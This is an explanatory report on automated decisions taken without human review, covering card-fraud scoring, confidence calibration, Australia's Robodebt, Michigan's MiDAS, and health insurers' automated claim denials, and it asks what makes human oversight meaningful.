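# Letting AI decide without human review: oversight, visible errors and readiness

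## What it means for AI to decide without human review

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people or transactions, such as whether to pay a benefit, grant a loan, refuse an insurance claim or let a purchase through. Some of this software applies fixed rules written by programmers, and some uses AI models that learned patterns from past cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, counts both kinds as automated decision-making in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In many organisations, these decisions now take effect before anyone has looked at them.

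Online card payments are an everyday example. When a customer clicks "purchase" in a shop that uses the payment company Stripe, a fraud-detection system called Radar assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of the payment in under 100 milliseconds, according to Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineer's account from about 2023. Radar then gives the payment a risk score from 0 to 99. Stripe's documentation for shops, *Transaction risk prevention*, says that Radar by default blocks payments that score 75 or above, allows those from 65 to 74 but marks them as elevated risk, and allows those below 65 without a mark.

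People can intervene before or after the decision, but not during it, because 100 milliseconds is too little time for a person even to read the amount. Before any payment arrives, the shop can write its own rules, such as requiring extra authentication for certain scores. After the decision, some of Stripe's plans place elevated-risk payments in a queue, where an employee can review them and refund the doubtful ones, ideally before the goods ship. A wrongly blocked payment usually reaches a person only if the customer complains. Even then, Stripe does not retry the payment, so the shop can only add the customer to an allow list for future purchases.

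### Three arrangements of oversight

"Human in the loop" means a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. "Human on the loop" means decisions take effect without approval while a person monitors them and can stop or reverse them. A solely automated decision takes effect with no meaningful human involvement. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. A practical test is whether decisions still take effect while that person is away, as they do with a person on the loop but not with one in the loop.

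Baum and Laux point to an older scale of automation. At one level, the computer acts only if the human approves. At the next, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. A reviewer might see the same case and the same buttons in both systems, but only the second will act if the reviewer does nothing.

The timing of oversight also affects what a person can change. Someone watching a dashboard can stop the current decision, but someone who reads the logs every Friday can only change how the system treats next week's cases or try to repair the damage. Baum and Laux extend "on the loop" to include the Friday reader and whoever sets the system's limits in advance, although neither can help a customer at the moment a payment fails.

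One product often mixes all three arrangements. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change (in the loop), picks its own route unless the driver overrides it (on the loop), and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The braking is solely automated, even if somebody adjusted its sensitivity beforehand. A shop can divide its card payments the same way. Blocks at 75 and above are solely automated, and the review queue puts an employee on the loop for elevated-risk orders. If the shop also held every order over $5,000 until a manager released it, those orders would have a human in the loop. Because the answer changes from decision to decision, it makes little sense to ask whether the system as a whole has a human in the loop.

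The phrase "human in the loop" is also ambiguous because it came from several fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the person prevents harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises the action, and to machine learning, where the person's feedback trains the model. A company that advertises a human in the loop could mean any of these. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the metaphor hides more than it explains. They would rather ask where the person sits in the process, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening changes anything. Those are better questions, but the gate and the switch still seem worth keeping because they specify what happens by default.

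Much also hangs on the word "meaningful". Human involvement is meaningful when the reviewer, the person who checks the decision, has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. An employee who must click "approve" four hundred times an hour is formally a gate, but the decisions are solely automated in all but name. (European data protection law has its own test for this.)

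Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. The EDPS points out that once people accept outputs mainly because a machine produced them, a tool meant only to advise has in effect become an automated decision-maker.

### Errors, and why some stay silent

A fraud model can err by blocking an honest payment, which is a false positive, or by letting a fraudulent one through, which is a false negative. "Positive" means only that the system reported finding what it was looking for, so a medical test gives a false positive when it indicates a disease the patient doesn't have. Moving the threshold for blocking payments reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Stripe tells its customers that blocking more payments stops more fraud but also turns away more honest buyers.

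When a system looks for something rare, most of the cases it flags can be mistakes even if it is right about nearly all cases. Stripe's *Payment fraud detection*, a guide for shops, gives a hypothetical example in which 0.1% of payments are fraudulent and the system wrongly blocks 1% of the honest ones. Out of 100,000 payments, 100 would be fraudulent, and the system would block 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Even if it caught every fraud, it would block about ten honest payments for each fraudulent one, so 91% of its blocks would be mistakes. Yet it would be right about 99% of all payments. For its own system, Radar, Stripe puts wrong blocks at 0.1% of legitimate payments and fraud at around one payment in 1,000. Taken at face value, those figures mean that Radar blocks roughly one honest payment for every fraudulent one attempted.

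Errors also differ in how far they spread. A model may misjudge one unusual payment, such as a grandmother buying her first games console while abroad, without affecting anyone else. A systematic fault is a single defect that makes many decisions wrong in the same way. If a software update starts dropping the first zero from postcodes, every customer whose postcode begins with a zero looks like someone who doesn't know their own address. Twenty clerks would make different kinds of mistakes, and some would probably notice the missing zeros, but a single model repeats the error at full speed until somebody finds it. Because the fault has a single cause, the organisation can then fix it in one place and, if it kept records, work out which customers were affected.

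A silent error is a wrong decision that nobody in the organisation has recognised as wrong, which makes it hard to find. Missed fraud usually comes to light because the cardholder disputes the charge, although that can take weeks. A wrongly blocked payment produces no dispute. The customer knows the card was good, but the shop's records show only that Radar blocked the payment as risky.

When the outcome becomes known only for the people who were approved, researchers call it the problem of selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives loans, admissions and bail as examples. Nobody learns whether a rejected borrower would have repaid. A lender could watch its default rate fall and conclude that its model was improving, while the model was turning away more and more good borrowers.

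A company can estimate how many honest payments its model blocks by letting some of the payments it would have blocked go through. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk from his time at Stripe, Manapat proposed doing this for a random 5% of them. In his made-up example, 100,000 out of a million payments score above the blocking threshold. The company lets 5,000 of these through and later finds that 4,000 were fraudulent and 1,000 were honest. Because the sample is 5%, this suggests that about 20,000 of the high-scoring payments were honest, a number the company had no other way of estimating. To get this estimate, it lets through 4,000 frauds that it could have stopped. Manapat also suggested letting through more payments near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and almost none with the highest scores. Stripe still alters the reported score on a small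 subset of payments, partly to measure its false positives.

It is hard to know how common silent errors are, because they tend to go unnoticed. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used an AI model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model tagged 63% of them as containing a failure, and in 79% of the failures the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Some of that silence means little, because most of the conversations contained only one message from the user, who had no later chance to object. In longer conversations, the share of failures with no overt sign fell to 50%. Newer models failed much less often on a sample of the same requests. Most of their failures were also invisible, but this is weaker evidence because the test used only one-message exchanges.

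*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examines publicly documented failures of AI systems. In 19 of 36 incidents, no monitoring alert had fired, and people discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The count cannot include incidents that nobody has discovered.

### Confidence scores and calibration

Many systems attach a confidence score to each output, estimating how likely it is to be right. Organisations use these scores for escalation, which means passing a case from the automated system to a person under a rule set in advance. For example, a rule might send any case scored below 90% to a reviewer and let the rest take effect. The rule is only as reliable as the scores. Scores are calibrated if about 90% of the cases scored 90% are right, about 60% of those scored 60% are right, and likewise for other scores.

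A confidence score can be well calibrated and still be useless for sorting cases. A system that scores every case at 90% and is right nine times out of ten is perfectly calibrated, but its score doesn't help anyone choose which cases a person should see. A score can also be poorly calibrated but useful for sorting. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of settling each of 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The percentages were off, but given one conjecture that the model settled and one that it did not, the settled one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time, where chance would give 50%. An organization could use a score like that to order its review queue, but not to work out how many errors it was accepting.

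The Brier score is a common measure of stated confidence. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25% each time can expect 0.1875. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, and five did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367, although it was one of the more recent models tested. The paper also reports that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the evidence for this seems weak, since that model and the best-calibrated one both scored 0.103 after rounding.

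A more practical worry is that calibration may not hold when conditions change. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models from six companies 41 questions about financial documents, three times each. At first the folder held only the relevant files. Among answers given with at least 90% confidence, Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 94.5% confidence and was right 94.8% of the time, a near-exact match. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol averaged 98.5% confidence and was right 82.9% of the time.

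Sánchez then mixed the relevant files in with irrelevant ones. Fable 5's average confidence on its high-confidence answers barely changed, at 93.5%, but its accuracy on them fell to 88.9%. Under a rule that sends only cases below 90% confidence to a person, the share of wrong answers going through would have risen from about 5% to 11%, and the change would have been almost invisible in the confidence scores. The test was small, and Sánchez warns that some of its conclusions depend on the automatic grader. Still, an organisation that checked calibration only once, on tidy data, has little reason to assume that it holds on real data.

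The EDPS warns that a system can give a case a low confidence score and still decide it, unless someone has built in a way to hand the case to a person.

### Questions for comparing cases

How much human review a decision needs depends on the decision. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a mandatory questionnaire, with 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards, that places each automated system on one of four levels, based partly on how long its effects last and whether they can be reversed. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* described effects as often "reversible and brief" at the lowest level and often "irreversible and perpetual" at the highest. That version let systems on the lower two levels decide without direct human involvement but required a human to make the final decision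 on the upper two.

Four questions in the same spirit make it possible to set a payment filter beside a benefits office or a medical test.

1. How often does the system err, compared with the people it replaces? The people make mistakes too, and adding them to the machine does not guarantee an improvement. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. For card payments the comparison is a strange one, because no person ever made this decision in 100 milliseconds. The realistic alternatives are a slower check or none.

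2. What does an error cost, and who bears it? A false positive costs the shop a sale and the customer some embarrassment. A missed fraud also falls on the shop, since Stripe holds sellers responsible for the payments they accept. The business that can adjust the threshold therefore pays for errors in both directions, which gives it a reason to care about both. That reason weakens when the cost lands on somebody else.

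3. Can anyone undo it? A customer with a blocked card can try another one, and a shop can refund a payment but may not get the television back. Much depends on speed, because a decision that is reversible on Monday may not be by the end of the month.

4. Who would notice? With a missed fraud, the cardholder does, on the next statement. With a wrong block it is the customer at the checkout, who, as Stripe observes, often doesn't try again, and who has little reason to report the problem when another shop sells the same thing.

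## Robodebt and MiDAS: wrong government decisions that went uncorrected for years

A benefits agency that wrongly demands money has less reason than a shop to look for its mistakes, because people who owe nothing may pay anyway. In the 2010s, benefits agencies in Australia and the US state of Michigan automated the search for overpaid benefits, and both wrongly demanded money on a large scale. Australia's scheme became known as Robodebt, and Michigan's system was called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS.

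Both systems followed fixed rules written by people, and neither used machine learning. They still matter for AI because most of the damage came from how the agencies used the calculations. Decisions took effect before anyone reviewed them, the people affected had to prove them wrong, and the agencies were slow to act on evidence of errors. An agency that used an AI model in the same way could get the same outcome, and it might take longer to find the fault. A tribunal member could read Robodebt's rule and explain why it was wrong, which is much harder with a model that has learned its own patterns. If the agency trained that model on past debts, including those of people who had never replied to a letter, the model would probably repeat the old mistake.

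### How income averaging created debts

Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits through its Centrelink service, had to work out entitlement fortnight by fortnight. Under the Social Security Act 1991, someone who earned little or nothing in a fortnight could get help in that fortnight. But the tax office held the totals employers had reported, often for a whole financial year.

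Robodebt compared the two sets of records. According to the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the system used income averaging, which meant dividing the total income an employer reported evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer gave. If the average was higher than a recipient could earn without losing benefit, DHS assumed it had overpaid that person.

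For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lose her job and draw benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting zero income each time. The tax office has only her annual total of A$26,000. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 from Centrelink 13 times.

Her calculated debt depends on how quickly the benefit falls as income rises. Suppose recipients lose 50 cents for each dollar they earn above A$100 a fortnight, which is simpler than the real rules. The imaginary A$1,000 would then cost her A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all. DHS also added a 10% penalty, which it called a recovery fee, so her bill would come to A$6,435 even though she owes nothing.

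For the fortnights when she worked, the average understates her income, at A$1,000 instead of A$2,000. She wasn't claiming anything then, so this error doesn't cancel out the overstatement for the fortnights when she was out of work. The same is true for anyone who claims only while out of work.

Averaging does no harm when someone's pay is steady all year. It would also have been harmless in this example if the employer had given exact dates, because the system would have spread the A$26,000 over the 13 fortnights of work. But employers only had to give the financial year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explained on Austaxpolicy that people without standard full-time hours were unlikely to have steady earnings. Averaging was a particular problem for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. The method therefore worked worst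 for many of the people most likely to need a benefit for part of the year.

### The check that DHS removed

DHS had matched its records against tax data for years before Robodebt, but a mismatch only started an inquiry. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the figures still didn't agree, required the employer to supply more detailed pay information. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing the ones with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment. They sometimes used averaging, but in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement.

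The plan for Robodebt covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and the predicted savings depended on handling most of them without an officer. After the full launch in September 2016, DHS sent 20,000 notices a week, about as many as the number of cases its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

Recipients now had to do the work that officers had done. A letter told them to go online and explain the difference between the tax data and what they had reported. If they didn't reply, or DHS didn't accept their explanation, the system averaged the income and raised a debt. This reversed the burden of proof, because recipients had to prove that they didn't owe money. Doing so could require payslips from five years earlier, but DHS's website had told people to keep them for only six months, and some employers had since gone out of business. DHS also left its compliance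 division's telephone number off the letters to push people online.

DHS counted a failure to reply against the recipient, even though it had good reason to expect that many people wouldn't reply. It sent letters to old addresses, or to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. Some people who did reply logged in and correctly confirmed their annual total, and the system then averaged it without having warned them. By 27 January 2017, on DHS's own figures, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, which was 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

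In effect, recipients had become the reviewers of their own debts, but the debt notice didn't explain the calculation and recipients had no power to change the result.

Putting employees back into the process wouldn't have solved this by itself. In the manual version DHS ran in 2015, staff also relied on the tax data to raise a debt when nobody responded. The check that mattered was asking the employer when the person had worked.

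### Warnings from 2014 to 2019

The first warning came before the scheme began. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. Policy staff added that debts calculated this way might be wrong. In February 2015, DHS told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change.

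The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a DHS official had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading DSS officers while they were preparing the proposal.

Public warnings followed within months of the full launch. In December 2016 and January 2017, the Australian press reported on many people with plainly wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of them from a debt collector. One report described a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the minister in December to explain how averaging produced false debts. DHS paused the system in January to fix operational problems, but kept averaging when it later resumed.

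The scheme then survived an outside investigation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, asked whether averaging was lawful. DSS supplied a new in-house legal opinion that supported averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and said, falsely, that DHS had since changed the process to fix the problems identified in that opinion.

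In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts from the available information, and ministers later cited his report against their critics. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It concluded that it lacked the admissible evidence to refer either official for prosecution, and that the other four people it investigated had not acted corruptly.

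Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could examine the facts afresh and set a debt aside. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, counts 431 first-level decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned averaging as proof of a debt, and about 114 that accepted it in the circumstances of the case. In March 2017 one tribunal member, Professor Carney, held that averaging was unlawful.

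DHS followed the tribunal's directions in each individual case but went on averaging everybody else's income. Its lawyers found no legal error to challenge in the rulings, but DHS felt free to reject their reasoning because not every tribunal member agreed with it. This was easier because first-level hearings were private and the tribunal didn't publish the decisions. Decisions at the next level usually were published, so an appeal would have drawn attention to the problem. Kyrou quotes a May 2018 recommendation against one challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". DHS didn't tell the tribunal about the earlier rulings in later cases, so each new applicant had to make the argument from the beginning. According to the Royal Commission, the head of the department never learned of the rulings, despite being legally required to take account of them.

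In August 2018 an outside law firm sent DSS draft advice that averaging was not permissible. DSS neither had the advice finalised nor acted on it. Two recipients then took their cases to the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence of a steady income. On 19 November 2019 the minister announced that DHS would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged tax data. Kyrou dates the scheme's final end to June 2020.

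The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. These sums don't give an error rate, because the government cancelled averaged debts even when recipients did owe something. It also settled a class action in November 2020, and a further class action, known as Knox, led to another settlement. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people are due compensation. In September 2026, parliament passed a law to protect the Knox payments, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

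DHS hadn't examined most of the debts, so it didn't know which ones were wrong. But people in government had known since 2014 that averaging could produce false debts. They didn't know how often it did, which DHS could have estimated by asking employers for the pay records behind a few hundred randomly chosen debts. It is less certain that an estimate would have changed anything, given how the departments treated the legal advice and the tribunal's rulings.

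### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the US$47 million MiDAS system in October 2013. FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) cites a state report that described the system as designed to work "without human intervention". Like Robodebt, MiDAS produced claims that people owed money, but it also produced findings that they had committed fraud by lying on purpose.

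Claimants described how MiDAS made fraud findings in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a lawsuit that reached a federal appeals court in 2019. When MiDAS detected income that a claimant hadn't reported, it sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often only to the claimant's online account with the agency. Many of these people had stopped drawing benefits and had no reason to log in. If they didn't answer within ten days, the system recorded fraud.

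The claimants also alleged that MiDAS could itself create a mismatch by spreading an employer's reported quarterly wages evenly across the weeks of the quarter. A carpenter who lost his job halfway through a quarter would then appear to have been earning wages while he claimed benefits. Robodebt made the same mistake by averaging income over a year.

Michigan's Auditor General found in February 2016 that MiDAS had also approved and paid claims and later denied them, which turned the payments into alleged debts. A mismatch or a late denial can at most show that the agency overpaid someone, not that the person meant to deceive anyone. An unanswered questionnaire can't show intent to deceive either.

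Some people learned of the accusation from a bill. Theresa Martin, who had claimed benefits in 2013 while underemployed, told Northern Express that a demand for almost US$9,000 arrived in the mail. The state eventually accepted that she was innocent. Other people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The article also covers a second state audit, from April 2016, which found that the agency needed to explain more clearly why it was accusing people. Poor notices in 2014 had kept people from appealing in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

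### How often MiDAS was wrong

The first results of the state's review, made public in December 2016, showed a 93% error rate in cases the computer had decided, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The agency then worked through about 28,000 more fraud cases dating from 2013 to 2015. By May 2017, it had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

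According to the agency's final figures, from August 2017, MiDAS alone made about 40,000 fraud findings between October 2013 and August 2015, and 85% were wrong. Employees played some part in about 22,600 others, and 44% of those were wrong.

Employees may have halved the error rate, but the comparison isn't an experiment, and the cases that reached an employee could have been different to begin with. Someone at the agency took part in each of these accusations of fraud, yet 44% of them were wrong, which is hard to reconcile with a meaningful review. If those employees saw only the same wage mismatch and unanswered questionnaire, they had little basis for reaching a different answer.

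This high error rate is not very surprising. If few claimants cheat, even a good test can flag more honest people than cheats, as with card fraud, and a mismatch between two sets of wage records was a poor test.

### Why the errors in Michigan stayed hidden

Australia's Royal Commission could trace knowledge of the fault through emails, but it is harder to say when Michigan's managers first knew. Local television had begun reporting false accusations by about spring 2015. Open Minds reports, from the state auditor's work, that tribunals upheld the agency's fraud findings in only 8% of appeals. That should have been alarming well before the press coverage. But appeals are a weak signal of error when few people file them, and nobody could appeal in time against an accusation they hadn't seen. Anyone who looked only at the total could have mistaken thousands of unchallenged findings for proven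 fraud.

Fully automated findings ended in August 2015, and that autumn the agency promised that employees would double-check the system's results. The old findings still stood while the state reviewed the cases. Democrats in the state legislature described families who had lost their homes or gone bankrupt, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud*. The US$20.8 million in refunds returned money the agency had collected but couldn't undo these losses.

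The courts took longer still. In 2019, the appeals court in the *Cahoo* case let the plaintiffs pursue their claims that agency officials had violated due process. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants could seek damages from the state itself for violating their right to due process. The state agreed to a US$20 million settlement later that year.

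| | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|
| Full launch | September 2016, after pilots in 2015 | October 2013 |
| First internal knowledge | Late 2014 | Unclear; by August 2015 at the latest |
| First public warning | December 2016 | About spring 2015 |
| Halt | 19 November 2019 | August 2015 |
| Correction of past cases | Refunds announced in 2020 | Review finished in August 2017; settlement in 2022 |

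MiDAS made findings by itself for less than two years, but Michigan took another two years to review them. Correcting a faulty system's past decisions is a separate job from stopping the system, and it can take longer. Michigan had files to re-examine. Australia instead cancelled the averaged debts in bulk, which was quicker and probably fairer to people who could no longer find their payslips.

### What Australia has changed since

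The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations. It called for a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear way to seek review, plain explanations on departmental websites, and business rules and algorithms open to independent experts. It also proposed a body with the power to monitor and audit automated systems.

The tribunal has changed the most. A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. It must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, and its president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems that show up in its cases. It can compel an agency to attend a hearing, and a senior panel can give rulings that other members must consider in similar cases. Kyrou thinks that with these powers, the tribunal would have confronted Robodebt by March 2017. This seems plausible, although he concedes the department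 could have avoided a panel ruling by offering to settle. The tribunal still can't act until somebody appeals.

A smaller failure has since shown that software can keep making unlawful decisions after the law changes. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, jobseekers who repeatedly miss obligations such as interviews can lose their payments. Cancellation used to be compulsory after persistent failures. AAP News' *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled* explains that a law passed in 2022 instead required a human decision-maker to consider the person's circumstances first. The software kept cancelling payments as before, cutting off 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024.

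In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* found these cancellations unlawful. This time the arithmetic was correct, but the system still applied the old law, and the agencies hadn't made sure that anyone updated the system. The responsible department, Employment and Workplace Relations, received draft advice about the legal risk in March 2024 and kept the system running. InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* quotes the Ombudsman's view that the department had chosen "to pass the risk" to jobseekers. The department had also failed to set up a Digital Protections Framework, a safeguard that the 2022 law required.

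The cancellations harmed far fewer people than Robodebt, but the harm is more immediate. People can sometimes dispute a false debt before paying it, but someone whose income stops may be unable to pay the rent the next day. A second Ombudsman report, in December 2025, examined how the agencies were correcting the cancellations, and the department accepted the recommendations that concerned it. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* sets out its plan to remove automated steps during 2026 from decisions that the law requires a person to make.

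Reform of the general law on automated decisions has been slow. The government agreed in 2023 to consider a framework, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that closed in January 2025. In July 2026 the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework for federal agencies (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*).

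Senate committees examine new laws that let software make decisions. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note Automated decision making* (2026) lists what they look for, including whether a system would apply fixed criteria to cases that someone should judge individually. That test would have given them reason to question the jobseeker cancellations. It would have helped less with Robodebt, because its designers kept income averaging out of the Cabinet proposal and never asked parliament to authorise it.

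On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill. It would require agencies to assess the risks before automating significant decisions and to explain those decisions to the people affected, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). High-risk systems would need a way for a person to override them. The bill would also create a public register of systems and let the Ombudsman audit them, so an outsider could check whether the software follows current law without waiting for someone to lose a payment and complain.

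## Health insurers' automated denials: brief human sign-off and few appeals

In Michigan, 44% of the fraud findings that involved an employee were still wrong. American health insurance provides more evidence on how much a person's sign-off helps, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Insurers employ doctors called medical directors to do this, and regulators expect them to read the patient's records and judge whether the treatment was medically necessary. Patients have sued two large insurers, Cigna and UnitedHealth, claiming that software in effect made those judgements.

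### PxDx: 1.2 seconds per denial

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system from internal documents and interviews with former employees. Cigna keeps a list of the tests and procedures it accepts for each illness. When a bill arrives, the software marks the claim for denial if the procedure isn't listed for that diagnosis. These steps don't require AI. A medical director then signs the denials electronically in batches without opening the patients' files.

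One former Cigna doctor said 50 denials took about ten seconds. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At ten minutes per claim, the same denials would have taken 50,000 hours, the full-time work of more than 150 doctors over the two months.

Checking a claim only against the list can miss information in the patient's file. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had bone pain, and a US$350 blood test confirmed that he was short of vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his records and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

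On paper, PxDx had a human in the loop, but if ProPublica's account is right, the denials were in effect solely automated. (European courts have faced a similar question about drivers for ride-hailing apps.)

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but it declined to explain further. Cigna also said that these reviews happen after treatment, so a denial affects only who pays. That makes PxDx less dangerous than a system that can stop treatment, though the patient still gets the bill.

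Cost helps explain the design. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial properly could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests themselves, so Cigna had simply paid many small claims. PxDx made it cheap to refuse them. In 2014 Cigna added a nerve test to the list after estimating that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save US$2.4 million, or about US$135 per denial. Cigna also estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Alan Muney, who led the system's development, defended it as a way to refuse claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and said that everyone gains when insurers don't pay for unneeded care.

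Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that it had broken a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim, The Hospitalist reported. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed but found that the plaintiffs hadn't yet alleged enough to claim benefits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that he also accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Patients apparently find it hard to tell whether software decided their claim.

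By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the lawyers were sharing witness interviews with a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed 29 October 2026 as the date for the plaintiffs to seek class certification, which is permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected. Cigna's reply would follow in January 2027. The courts have not yet decided whether the reviews were lawful.

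### nH Predict: an estimate that may become a target

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Its members can instead join a private plan through Medicare Advantage. Some people in these plans need weeks of care in a skilled nursing facility after a hospital stay, and the plan has to decide how long to keep paying. UnitedHealth gives this work to its subsidiary naviHealth, which uses a tool called nH Predict. The tool uses data on past patients to estimate how long someone will stay, how much they will recover and what help they will need at home.

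UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the process. About 2,000 care coordinators, licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but can't deny it. They use nH Predict to help set the date for reviewing a patient's stay. On that date, the coordinator collects records from the facility and either approves more days or refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors. UnitedHealth says the director then applies Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict. Its description of this step doesn't include how long a director spends on each case.

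The estimate could still influence the result. Suppose nH Predict predicts a 17-day stay for a woman with a broken hip, and her coordinator schedules a review for day 15. If the estimate had been 30 days, it might have been another two weeks before anyone questioned her stay.

A more serious concern is that the estimate became a target for staff. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a report by the health news site STAT that managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the report is accurate, coordinators could approve more days but would have missed their goal by doing so. UnitedHealth has said that the tool is only a guide.

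The families and patients who sued in November 2023 allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care, which the company denies. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that it didn't cover the services he received after its denial, but disputes the family's account of why.

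The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a 2024 US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled since it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But naviHealth's staff and procedures arrived with the software, so the increase doesn't measure the software's effect alone. It also doesn't measure how many of the extra denials were wrong.

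The lawsuit may not settle whether the denials were medically right either. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining contract dispute is over whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. Even if the plaintiffs win, the court will have ruled only on who made the denials.

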